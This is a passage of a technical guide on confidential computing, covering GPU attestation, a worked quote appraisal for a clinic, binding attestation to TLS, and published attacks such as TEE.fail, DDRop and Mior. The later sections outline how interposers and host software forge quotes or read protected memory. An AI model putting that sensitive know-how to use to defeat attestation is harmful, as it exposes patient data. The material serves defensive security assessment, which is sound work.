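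The software inside the virtual machine has to close this gap. The driver there uses a protocol called SPDM to set up an encrypted session with the GPU that the machine actually uses, and requests the report over that session. Another program in the machine then checks the report and allows work to start only if it passes. The processor's measurements show that this driver and this program are running, so the adviser who examines the code should look for these steps, including what happens when the GPU's check fails. These steps help only if the quote is genuine. The TEE.fail attack, covered in a later section, combined a forged quote with a GPU report borrowed from elsewhere.

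The "ready" setting in NVIDIA's driver can be mistaken for attestation evidence, but it isn't. In full confidential mode, the GPU accepts no work until software in the virtual machine sets it to "ready", normally after attestation. CENSUS notes that the attestation report does not record this state. NVIDIA (2025) lists as a known issue in its August release notes that the GPU is already "ready" in developer mode, which relaxes some protections for performance testing. Attestation fails in developer mode, so only a host that skips attestation would miss the difference between the two modes.

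### What the closed design leaves exposed

A valid GPU report shows that NVIDIA's firmware is running, but not how well that firmware protects data. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, tried to assess this from the outside. They modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to log what it did, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. The sources sometimes conflicted. For example, an NVIDIA talk and the patents differed on which small security processor inside the GPU handles attestation. The researchers consider the difference harmless because both processors are in the part of the GPU that users have to trust anyway.

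Their account of start-up is fairly complete. One security processor starts from read-only code and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware that the driver delivers. The GPU's main control processor then establishes a shared secret with the driver through SPDM, and both sides derive 44 separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. CENSUS also counted 44 keys in use.

A firewall also cuts the host off from most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading the whole 16-megabyte register space, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and on. With the mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, and 1,042 locations still returned a value. NVIDIA has not published what those locations do, and the researchers have asked it to do so.

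They then followed six routes by which data travel between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Route | What the host could see or do |
|---|---|
| Commands to the control processor | See the plain-text headers and queue positions; possibly reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Transfers through the control processor | Infer the size of large transfers from their timing |
| Reports of memory errors | See that an error occurred; low risk |
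| Shared memory management | Alter some control structures, though signatures may stop any false commands |
| Clearing of GPU memory | Watch the clearing and tamper with the signal that it has finished |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's main programming interface | Unknown, because the code is closed |

These experiments exposed information about activity, such as which operations ran and roughly how large they were, but none recovered a user's data. However, user data and model weights travel by the CUDA route, so the unknown entry matters most to the clinic. The researchers saw CUDA software fetch encryption keys of the expected kinds, which suggests that it encrypts this traffic, but they could not follow the data all the way.

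The tests covered single H100s on an AMD server, with drivers from the 550 and 570 series, so Blackwell GPUs and newer drivers may behave differently. The study shows that an outsider can confirm much less about the GPU than about the Linux kernel in the same virtual machine, but it does not show that a confidential GPU leaks patient letters. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA.

### Which GPUs encrypt their memory and links

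Data must be in plain text while a GPU computes on them, but the GPU's memory and its links to other GPUs could still be encrypted. Published accounts differ on which GPU generations encrypt the memory and links. NVIDIA's documents show which generations encrypt the links but give incomplete information about memory.

| GPU | Encrypts its memory | Encrypts links to other GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | No | No, in the mode for eight GPUs |
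| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | NVIDIA's documents do not establish it | Yes, for up to eight GPUs |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Yes, for memory chips outside the GPU package | Not applicable with one GPU per machine |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | NVIDIA claims protection without specifying encryption | Yes, across 72 GPUs |

Some of the confusion comes from NVLink, the H100's direct links to other GPUs. NVIDIA's original security model required the sending GPU to encrypt everything that crossed them. This slowed the links, so NVIDIA introduced a mode called Protected PCIe, which treats them as trusted and sends unencrypted data over them. A respondent in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that a physical attacker could read that traffic. The attacker would need a rare protocol analyser and would have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb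 the signal enough for the user to notice.

Blackwell has encryption hardware in the links themselves. According to the August 2025 white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a virtual machine can use up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted links. But NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still limited each confidential virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU. A customer later confirmed, in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200s worked with encrypted links under the 590 driver. A host with Blackwell GPUs may lack the feature if its driver is older, so the engineer should check the driver version as well as the GPU model.

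NVIDIA states that the H100 does not encrypt the memory inside its package, which the company considers safe from everyday physical attack tools. Chrapek and colleagues wrote that Blackwell does encrypt its memory. The NVIDIA release notes support this for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the package, where a probe could reach them more easily. They contain no such statement for the B200, which has its memory inside the package. The white paper mentions keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories" without naming a model, but this cannot be true of the H100. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists memory as protected but does not specify how.

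So the clinic should assume that its B200 holds letters in plain text in its own memory until NVIDIA says otherwise. Reading them there would require opening the package and probing it, which Gu and colleagues say would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA says confidential mode isn't meant to resist such attacks. The links between GPUs don't matter to a clinic whose model fits on one GPU.

### A worked appraisal

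In this example, the clinic's engineer checks the server on a Monday morning before any letters go out. The GPU values come from the sample token in Intel's documentation. The processor's measurements are invented. They use the three-digit arithmetic from earlier and include only one of the four runtime registers.

| Field | Expected value | Reported value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Processor* | | | |
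| Certificate chain | Ends at Intel's root, none revoked | As expected | Pass |
| Patch status | Up to date | Up to date | Pass |
| Debug flag | Off | Off | Pass |
| TDX module (MRSEAM) | 604 | 604 | Pass |
| Firmware (MRTD) | 412 | 412 | Pass |
| Bootloader and kernel (RTMR1) | 248 | 373 | **Fail** |
| REPORTDATA | Hash of the clinic's nonce and the server's key | As expected | Pass |
| *GPU* | | | |
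| Chip | GB100 (Blackwell) | GB100 | Pass |
| Nonce | dfd20f0d… | dfd20f0d… | Pass |
| Debug status | Disabled | Disabled | Pass |
| Certificate status | Good | Good | Pass |
| VBIOS version | 97.00.C5 or later | 97.00.D9.00.35 | Pass |
| Driver version | 590 or later | 590.48.01 | Pass |
| Measurements against manifests | Success | Success | Pass |
| Overall GPU result | True | True | Pass |

The engineer looks up the failed register in the log that came with the quote. It lists a bootloader with the hash 095 and a kernel with the hash 858. Starting from zero, the register becomes 95 and then 95 × 37 + 858 = 4,373, which leaves 373. This equals the signed value, so the log is a true record of what went into the register. The clinic's reference list has the same bootloader but a kernel with the hash 733, which gives 95 × 37 + 733 = 4,248 and leaves 248. The register therefore failed because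 the kernel is not the one the clinic expected.

The quote doesn't show whether the host installed a security update over the weekend or a kernel that copies letters. The clinic holds back the letters while the host supplies the source code and build instructions for the new kernel. If the adviser approves the changes and gets the hash 858 by building the kernel from that source, the clinic adds 373 to its accepted values for the register and repeats the check with a fresh nonce.

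The GPU's eight passed checks are weak evidence in the meantime. The unknown kernel loads the driver and the program that checks the GPU, so it could have forwarded a report from a GPU somewhere else. A clinic that looked only at the overall GPU result would have missed this and sent its letters that morning.

### Keeping the checks current

Intel publishes a list that assigns a status to each combination of security version numbers. When Intel fixes a flaw and updates the list, an unchanged server whose quote passed yesterday can be rated out of date. The clinic needs a rule for this in advance. For example, the host might have two weeks to patch a minor flaw, while letters stop at once for a flaw that exposes memory. AMD's version numbers need the same kind of rule, and the engineer sets the lowest acceptable value for each.

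The engineer also has to set minimum versions for the GPU. The verifier fetches the manifest for the versions listed in the report, so an old driver release with a known flaw can still match its manifest. In the example, the minimum VBIOS version comes from NVIDIA's release notes for the B200.

Always requiring the newest version can cause problems. When CENSUS installed driver 565 instead of the 550 release in the deployment guide, the virtual machine's kernel crashed. A host may therefore have good reasons to stay on an older release for a while. CENSUS also could not divide its H100 into smaller isolated GPUs for separate customers, a feature that NVIDIA offers outside this setup, and did not learn why. A clinic with a small model may therefore have to rent a whole GPU.

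Each planned update changes some reference values. The host should announce the update and provide its source code so that the adviser can calculate the new measurements before the servers restart. The clinic accepts both the old and the new values during the changeover, then deletes the old ones so that the host cannot go back to a flawed version unnoticed.

A maker can revoke a certificate if a key leaks or it discovers a compromised device. The GPU certificates in Intel's sample token expire in 9999, so in practice NVIDIA can retire such a GPU only by revoking its certificate. A verifier that skips the revocation check would accept that GPU indefinitely. The sample also includes a nonce check on the revocation service's response, which prevents a host from replaying a response from before the revocation. The manifests' certificates in the sample expire much sooner, in October and December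 2027, and a check that has worked for months could then start to fail even if nothing is wrong with the server.

How often to repeat the whole procedure is partly a matter of judgement. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, but its release notes recommend regular attestations. A single check at start-up won't detect a later revocation or change in patch status, and a restart can bring up different software. Attestation adds nothing to the time each letter takes, so a sensible routine for the clinic is a full check with a new nonce every morning and whenever the server restarts or the connection drops.

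## Tying the evidence to the connection

In the Monday appraisal, one field of the processor's quote held a hash of the clinic's nonce and the server's key. The clinic needs a check like this because a quote describes one machine, but the letters go to whichever machine is at the other end of the network connection. The hosting company controls the network around its servers, so without the check it could fetch a valid quote from the confidential virtual machine and hand it to the clinic over a connection that ends on an ordinary computer. The measurements would all pass, but the company's staff could read the letters.

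A host can create the same gap accidentally. Many companies end customers' encrypted connections at a front-end server, which decrypts the traffic and passes it to the machines behind it. If that server runs outside the TEE, its administrators can read the decrypted traffic.

### Replay, relay and diversion

In a replay, the attacker presents old evidence:

1. The attacker saves a quote from the genuine server.
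2. Later, the clinic connects to the attacker's machine and asks for evidence.
3. The attacker sends the saved quote. The clinic accepts it and sends its letters.

A fresh nonce stops this, because the saved quote doesn't contain it. A relay gets round the nonce by fetching new evidence:

1. The clinic connects to the attacker's machine and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker forwards the nonce to the genuine server, which returns a fresh quote.
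3. The attacker passes the quote back. The clinic accepts it and sends its letters to the attacker.

In a diversion, the evidence does come from the machine at the other end, but the clinic has reached the wrong machine:

1. The clinic opens a connection to the hosting company's server.
2. The attacker steers the connection to another genuine TEE that runs identical software.
3. That machine sends its own valid quote. The clinic accepts it and sends its letters.

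A diversion can do harm even though the clinic has approved the software that receives the letters. The other machine may be in a room where the attacker can wire equipment to its memory, or in a country where the clinic is not allowed to send patient data.

### How a TLS connection starts

TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, starts each connection with a handshake. In the current version, TLS 1.3, the client sends a random number and a public value, and the server answers with its own. Each side combines the other's public value with its own private number to get the same shared secret. The server then sends its certificate and signs the messages so far with the matching private key, which shows that it owns the certificate. Both sides derive their encryption keys from the shared secret and the messages.

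A toy version uses powers of 5 and keeps the remainder after division by 23. The clinic's private number is 4 and the server's is 3. The clinic calculates 5⁴ = 625 and sends the remainder, 4. The server calculates 5³ = 125 and sends the remainder, 10. The clinic then calculates 10⁴ and the server calculates 4³, and both get a remainder of 18.

Now an attacker with the private number 2 sits between them and runs a separate exchange with each. The attacker sends both of them 5² = 25, which leaves a remainder of 2. The clinic computes the secret 2⁴ = 16, and the server computes 2³ = 8. Because a relay leaves the clinic and the genuine server with different secrets, evidence that depends on the secret would expose the relay.

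### Before, during or after the handshake

Attested TLS is an encrypted connection that includes the server's attestation. Designs differ in when the chip signs the evidence and what the server puts in the quote's caller-supplied field (REPORTDATA on Intel).

Intel's RA-TLS prepares the evidence before the handshake. A field in the quote ties it to the server's public key, and the server sends the quote in place of an ordinary TLS certificate. This leaves TLS unchanged and lets the server reuse a quote for many customers, but the quote could be of any age, which allows replay. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) points out that replacing the certificate also replaces the usual check of which server the client has reached, which allows diversion. The paper reports the same problem in a draft standard that produced its evidence during the handshake.

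In-handshake designs have the client send a nonce in its opening message. The server requests a quote over the nonce, usually combined with its public key, and returns the quote before the handshake ends. The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old quote. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2024) presented this approach as the option that could offer both high security and low delay.

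Post-handshake designs start with an ordinary TLS connection, including the ordinary certificate check. The client then sends a nonce over that connection and asks for evidence. In the version that Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, propose, the field contains

Hash(server's public key, exporter value)

The exporter value is a number that both ends calculate from the connection's secrets and the nonce. In the toy relay, the clinic would start from 16 and the genuine server from 8, so the two hashes would differ and the clinic would reject the quote.

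| When the chip signs | Typical field contents | Stops replay | Stops relay | Stops diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Server's public key | No | Only while the server's key stays secret | No |
| During the handshake | Nonce and server's public key | Yes | Only while the server's key stays secret | Not if evidence replaces the certificate |
| After the handshake | Server's public key and exporter value | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the client also checks the certificate |

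Attesting after the handshake requires an extra exchange of messages, which is the usual argument against it, but over short distances this adds little to the setup time. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) reports a small experiment by Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems, which makes confidential computing software. Connecting to a neighbouring machine took under 2 milliseconds. Setting up a connection with evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD's SEV-SNP and 1,020 on Intel's TDX, and checking the TDX evidence took another 340. With TDX, the clinic would wait about 1.4 seconds for each new connection, or about 23 minutes a day if it opened one for each of its 1,000 letters, so it should keep one connection open.

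Attesting after the connection is set up allows mistakes, because the connection is usable before the check is complete. Sardar's draft requires the client to send nothing sensitive until the evidence has passed, and quotes a proposal for a separate software layer that holds back all data until then. Repeating the check on the same connection has another weakness. At a March 2026 meeting, recorded in the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, Jonathan Hoyland noted that two successive attestations do not by themselves show that they came from the same device.

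### Seven ways to bind, and what ProVerif found

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested the in-handshake designs with ProVerif. This program represents a protocol's messages as symbols and searches for ways in which an attacker who controls the network could break a stated property. They modelled seven choices for the caller-supplied field:

| Field contents | Where it appears |
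|---|---|
| Random number from the client's opening TLS message | Meta's Private Processing, first version |
| Separate attestation nonce | No known product |
| Early exporter | No known product |
| Server's public key | No known product |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No known product |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, an industry prototype, Meta's updated specification |
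| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An earlier draft standard |

The early exporter is a number calculated from the client's opening message alone, so it contains nothing that only the two ends of the connection know.

The property they tested says that a client and a server that deal with the same piece of evidence must also share the same connection secret:

accepted(evidence, x) and produced(evidence, y) → x = y

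They defined three levels of binding, which differ in the secret that x and y stand for. Level 1 uses the secret from the key exchange, which was 18 in the toy example. Level 2 uses the key that encrypts the client's last handshake message, and level 3 uses the key that encrypts the data. A design that reaches one level also reaches the levels below it.

None of the seven reached even level 1, Sardar (2026) told the IETF's TLS mailing list in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*. The three researchers propose a different binding that reaches level 2 and also changes the message in which the server signs the handshake. They doubt that any in-handshake design can reach level 3 without damaging other properties of TLS. Much of the difficulty comes from the order of the messages, because the data key depends on the whole handshake up to the server's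 final message, but the server has to send its evidence before that message exists.

The model covers connections in which only the server authenticates itself. Proofs about a model can miss features of real software, but in this case a vendor confirmed the result. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's implementation without formal methods and not found the relay.

### What the attacker must already have

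The difficulty of the attack depends on what the field contains. If it contains only a number that the client sent, the quote isn't tied to a particular server. An attacker then needs only a position on the network to forward the number to a genuine machine, obtain a quote and complete the handshake with its own key.

If the field also identifies the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key, which the program inside the TEE normally generates fresh and keeps in protected memory. With that key, the attacker can sign its own handshake with the clinic and attach the genuine quote. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* lists physical access, side channels and flaws in how processors execute instructions as ways to extract the key.

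Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet add that the operator may have supplied the key from outside while the program was running, in which case a copy exists elsewhere. A key can also be guessable. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, where some random-number instructions could return poor values and still signal success. The attestation would not reveal either problem, because the chip signs whatever the program puts into the field without checking how the program made the key or who else holds it. The clinic's adviser therefore has to confirm from the source code that the program generates its key inside the TEE and never exports it.

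### CVE-2026-33697 and the later advisories

The researchers told a vendor about the attack in October 2025. In March 2026 it entered the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI on protected data, on AMD and Intel processors.

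By September 2026 Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues listed 14 published entries against in-handshake attestation. The lowest was scored 6.3 and the highest 9.0–10.0. Three of the 14 are the original Cocos AI flaw in different registries. Some of the worst scores come from other errors. In the entry rated 9.0–10.0, Edgeless Systems' software generated policies that missed some substitutions of a program image. In one rated 9.1, Cocos AI's check on AMD processors could accept evidence whose caller-supplied field was empty or missing. A post-handshake client that did not check the field would be just as exposed.

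The draft also compares the 7.5 with lower scores for attacks on the chips, and concludes that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because TEE.fail and a similar physical attack have no score. On 4 September, Privasys, whose software accounts for seven of the entries, followed the draft's recommendation to move to post-handshake attestation. The draft still counts Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable.

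### The replies

The makers of Cocos AI accepted the finding. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina concede that their protocol depends on one assumption, that the server's temporary private key never leaves the TEE. They consider the protocol secure as long as that holds, and they stress that every connection has a new key and a new report. An attacker would have to break the TEE's memory isolation and intercept the connection.

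They plan to adopt the level 2 binding, which they expect to prevent the relay attack, and then look at post-handshake designs. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet are less satisfied with level 2, since the key it covers does not encrypt the client's data. Miladinovic and colleagues also warned that Cocos AI switches off the standard certificate check and relies on its own code, so any bug in that code would leave a connection unverified. The entry about empty fields, published in August, describes a bug of this kind.

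In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) argues that sound constructions bind the evidence to the server's certificate and not just to a nonce, so a relay attack needs a private key leaked from the TEE or the chip. Sakurai assumes that the protected program has no bugs, in which case only a physical attack could leak the key. A certificate from the organisation that guards the machine would help rule out such an attack. Sakurai's assumption excludes Sardar's cases of poor random numbers and keys supplied from outside.

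At the March meeting, Ionuț Mihalcea, a co-author of a competing in-handshake proposal, asked why the analysis considered only a leak of the server's key. Sardar answered that this is the case in which the attack works, and that a brief leak is possible. On Intel servers, a physical attacker who can read memory may also be able to take the attestation key and forge quotes, and then no form of binding helps. The exporter value therefore matters most when the server's key leaks alone, for example through a software bug. Using it takes the clinic almost no effort, so the clinic should ask its host to put the exporter value in the field instead of relying on the nonce and key from Monday's quote.

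### Where the standard stands

The IETF's SEAT working group is writing a standard for attested TLS. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, restricts the group to TLS 1.3 and forbids changes to the protocol's handshake messages or key derivation. It also requires fresh evidence for each connection and formal analysis alongside the drafting. Sardar argues that an in-handshake design could not be secure without changes that the charter forbids.

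At the March meeting, the chairs wanted to settle the use cases first and judge the proposals against them. Yaron Sheffer asked the group to adopt a revised in-handshake draft, and Sardar objected that it still changed how keys are derived. By late September, the use cases were the group's only adopted document, according to the IETF's list. The in-handshake and post-handshake drafts, which share four authors, were still individual proposals. The in-handshake draft now has a post-handshake part for repeated checks. Sardar, who co-wrote the rival post-handshake draft, and colleagues think that part may stop relays but see no reason to keep the rest.

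Several companies have not waited for the standard. Sardar lists Google, Microsoft and SCONE as users of post-handshake attestation.

### Signing each reply

Even when the evidence is properly tied to the connection, only the clinic can be sure where the replies came from. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the same encryption keys, so the clinic could forge replies in its records, and a regulator reading them a year later could not tell. A signature on each reply solves this, because the clinic does not have the private key needed to make one.

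When the program in the confidential virtual machine starts, it creates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key into the caller-supplied field of a quote. This shows that a program with the measurements listed in the quote presented this key. For every letter, the program signs a short record containing a hash of the prompt, a hash of the reply and a request number that the clinic chose. The clinic stores the record with the letter, the quote, the certificates and that day's reference values.

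The regulator can then work backwards:

1. Hash the stored letter and reply, and compare the results with the signed record.
2. Check the record's signature with the public key.
3. Check that the quote contains the hash of that key.
4. Appraise the quote as the clinic's engineer did.

The result supports the claim that a single reply came from a specific program. A host that sent some letters to a cheaper machine could not produce valid signatures for them. Because each record covers one letter, the clinic can show the regulator one case without disclosing the others.

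Even if the server signs its replies, an attacker in the middle could read a letter, forward it to the genuine server and return the correctly signed reply. The clinic still needs the evidence to be bound to the connection.

The time of a reply needs separate evidence because the host controls the server's clock. Yaroslav Rosomakho, one of SEAT's chairs, writes in Sardar's draft that a timestamp alone is not the same as freshness, though a short validity period and a trustworthy clock can be enough. The clinic could have an independent timestamping service sign the hash of each record on the same day. Numbering requests consecutively would also let the regulator notice if the clinic left out a letter.

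A stolen signing key does more lasting damage than a stolen connection key, because the thief can forge records for as long as readers accept the quote. The program should therefore create a new signing key every morning, when the clinic repeats its full check, and erase the old one. Records that already have an outside timestamp would then stay credible even if a later key leaked.

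## Judging whether a valid attestation can have been forged

Every check so far assumes that only a genuine chip can sign a valid quote, and that the measurements in the quote were correct when the chip signed it. Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers showed that both assumptions can fail on commercial servers, in one case using parts that cost $159. So even when a quote passes every check, the clinic's engineer has to judge who could have forged it and what they would have needed.

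An attacker who steals a chip's signing key can forge quotes with any content on any computer. One who changes a measurement before the chip signs it gets a genuine signature on a false record, but only from that machine. One who can read the virtual machine's memory doesn't need to forge a quote, because the server sends the same quote whether or not it leaks patient letters.

### What large protected memory cost

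The original SGX, in Intel's PC processors, gave three guarantees about the data it encrypted in memory. Suppose one memory location holds 0 for a routine letter and 1 for an urgent one.

- *Randomised encryption* produces a different ciphertext (the encrypted form of the data) at every write, even if the value stays the same. Without it, the location only ever shows two ciphertexts, and an observer who works out which is which can read every later value.
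- *Integrity* means that the processor notices an altered ciphertext. Without it, the processor decrypts the altered version and carries on with whatever comes out.
- *Freshness* means that the processor notices an out-of-date ciphertext, even a genuine one. Without it, an attacker can put back yesterday's 0 after the program has written a 1.

Server processors no longer use randomised encryption. They also no longer guarantee freshness against someone with access to the memory wires, and they offer integrity protection against such a person only as an option, if at all. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attribute the change to the amount of memory that servers need. Intel wanted to raise the protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

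Processors handle memory in units of 64 bytes, so that increase took the number of units from about 8 million to about 17 billion. To guarantee freshness, the processor has to know the latest version of each unit. Billions of version numbers don't fit on the chip, so they would have to be stored in ordinary memory, where they need protection too, and every access to the data would require further accesses to the version numbers. Sakurai notes that Intel discontinued the PC version partly because of its performance.

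Servers now use an encryption method in which the ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data. According to Intel's technical paper on memory protection (2026), TDX runs by default in a mode called logical integrity, and an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a 28-bit check value to each unit of memory.

| Threat | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
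| Software reads, alters or replays memory | Protected | Protected |
| Physical attacker reads memory | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Physical attacker alters memory | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Physical attacker replays old memory | Not protected | Not protected |

Memory encryption only partly protects data from being read, because it is secure only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once. It should stop a thief who removes a memory module, but not someone who watches the memory traffic while the server runs.

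### Attacks on the memory wires

An interposer is a small circuit board placed between a processor and its memory to watch or alter the traffic. Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. At that price, vendors of TEE-based products could dismiss the threat as practical only in a laboratory.

WireTap, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published in September 2025, refuted that argument for servers with older DDR4 memory. The researchers recovered an SGX attestation key only by watching memory traffic, which was possible because the encryption was not randomised. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives the cost as under $1,000 and the time as under 45 minutes. With a forged quote, the team joined a blockchain's test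 network and received the secret seed that its nodes share.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM at about the same time. Their interposer cost about $50 and altered the traffic instead of monitoring it. According to Intel, this lets an attacker read and write SGX-protected memory at will. The attack also worked only on DDR4.

In October 2025 the WireTap team extended its method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to TDX. This attack, TEE.fail, also cost under $1,000. On a machine with all of Intel's patches, it recovered the provisioning certification key, which signs the attestation key in Intel's chain. With it, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign any quote without using a TEE. According to the Ritual employee's post, a quote with nonsensical measurements still passed verification at Intel's highest rating.

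The researchers then ran a web interface for a language model with no TEE protection and passed NVIDIA's attestation check by using the report of a GPU in a different computer. Only software inside the confidential virtual machine can confirm that the GPU is local (see the section on checking evidence). A forged quote can list that software's measurements even when it isn't running, so one stolen Intel key also defeated the GPU check.

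On AMD's Zen 5 servers, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a widely used cryptographic library inside a confidential virtual machine, but it did not recover AMD's attestation key. The extraction worked despite a newer AMD feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, because that feature does not hide it from someone reading the memory bus.

In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built an interposer that drops selected writes to DDR5 memory, so the processor keeps using old data. Its parts cost $159, excluding labour and research. The attacker needs control of the host's software and one brief visit to the machine, and can do everything else remotely. DDRop runs the memory at full speed, so it is harder to notice than TEE.fail, which had to slow the memory down.

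On TDX, the team showed that they could switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt and a 97% chance within five attempts. They then copied the machine's memory and restored the original contents, which left the machine running with an unchanged attestation status. The clinic's engineer, who checks the debug bit every morning, would have seen nothing wrong.

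They also overwrote the launch measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one, and the TDX module issued a valid report with the false value. The runtime registers would not expose this, because the first firmware to run submits the first hashes, and rogue firmware can submit the expected ones. In the Monday example, the quote could have shown 412 for the firmware and 248 for the bootloader and kernel, whatever was running.

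The debug attack works only in logical integrity mode, while the forged measurement works in both modes. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited and that no simple software patch is possible.

### Attacks from the host's own software

Attacks that need no interposer have also broken AMD's confidential virtual machines. The parts of an AMD server chip communicate over an internal network called the Infinity Fabric. ETH Zurich researchers explain in *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* that the server's BIOS (its start-up firmware) and hypervisor can configure this network, although neither is trusted under SEV-SNP. AMD's secure processor sets up SEV-SNP's protections by writing to memory over the same network, and its design relies on those writes arriving.

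Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, rerouted this traffic so that the secure processor finished starting up without the protections in place. They could then read and write a victim's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the attack succeeded every time. AMD fixed the flaw, but others of the same kind followed. *BREAKFAST* (2026) describes an attack that sent the secure processor's requests to other components on the chip, and attributes it to several systemic weaknesses in the interconnect.

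In *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), the traffic went to the right place, but the secure processor worked with outdated memory contents while the main processor cores held newer ones. An attacker who controlled the hypervisor could use this mismatch to switch a production virtual machine into debug mode. The paper reports that the attack had a 100% success rate on the two chips tested, one Zen 4 and one Zen 5, and gave read and write access to the victim's memory. AMD accepted that the flaw was within its threat model, but its bulletin, *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, describes the danger more narrowly, as a loss of integrity that could corrupt data.

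*Mior* (2026) redirects the secure processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team read and wrote a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, and AMD's secure processor signed that measurement. The attacker must control the BIOS, the hypervisor and a device such as a graphics card, which an AI server already contains. The team tested one Zen 5 chip and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. Neither the fix for the Fabricked attack nor ciphertext hiding stops Mior.

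Skyfall, published the same week, leaks data without forging an attestation. It reads what a failed start of a virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache, the small fast memory inside the chip. *SKYFALL* lists the saved state of SEV-SNP virtual machines among the data exposed. The Hacker News reports that the team, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They had changed the machine's kernel to pause while the key could be read, and they say that a real attacker could use a known technique instead. If the leaked key were the one that protects the clinic's connection, it would make the relay attacks of the previous section possible.

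Hosts can also exploit data that no measurement covers. At start-up, a host gives each virtual machine tables that describe its hardware, and these can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs. The Ritual employee's post describes an attack called BadAML that uses these programs to reach private memory, and reports that Edgeless Systems reproduced it on SEV-SNP. Intel's firmware, if correctly configured, measures the tables into RTMR0, the register CENSUS did not try to predict, so the clinic should ask its host for the expected value and check the field against it.

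| Attack | Access and cost | Missing guarantee | Result | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical, under $1,000 | Randomised encryption | Stolen SGX attestation key, forged quotes | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, about $50 | Randomised encryption and freshness | Reading and writing of SGX memory | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, under $1,000 | Randomised encryption | Forged SGX and TDX quotes, borrowed GPU report | Out of scope, no fix planned |
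| DDRop (2026) | One physical visit, $159, and host software | Freshness | Forged TDX measurement, debug mode on a victim | Out of scope |
| Fabricked and BreakFAST (2026) | Host software | Reliable delivery of the secure processor's traffic | Broken isolation; Fabricked also forges reports | AMD fixed Fabricked |
| Staleus (2026) | Hypervisor | An up-to-date view of memory for the secure processor | Reading and writing of a victim's memory | In scope, bulletin and catalogue entry |
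| Mior (2026) | BIOS, hypervisor and a device | Reliable delivery of the secure processor's traffic | Reading and writing of memory, forged reports | Firmware updates |
| Skyfall (2026) | Hypervisor | Clean-up of the processor's cache | Leaked registers and keys | Microcode and firmware updates |

According to the research on the interconnect attacks, nobody can test the fabric's configuration exhaustively, because it spans dozens of interdependent components. Four attacks in one year support this. If an AMD server is fully patched, that is good evidence that its attestation wasn't forged with a known attack, but an unknown attack may already exist.

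### Whether the operator counts as an attacker

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent. Intel kept to that position in its announcement about the TEE.fail attack, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) cites the same exclusion as the reason it plans no mitigations. Intel could not fix its existing chips anyway, because, as it told Chuang and colleagues, microcode cannot change the encryption engine.

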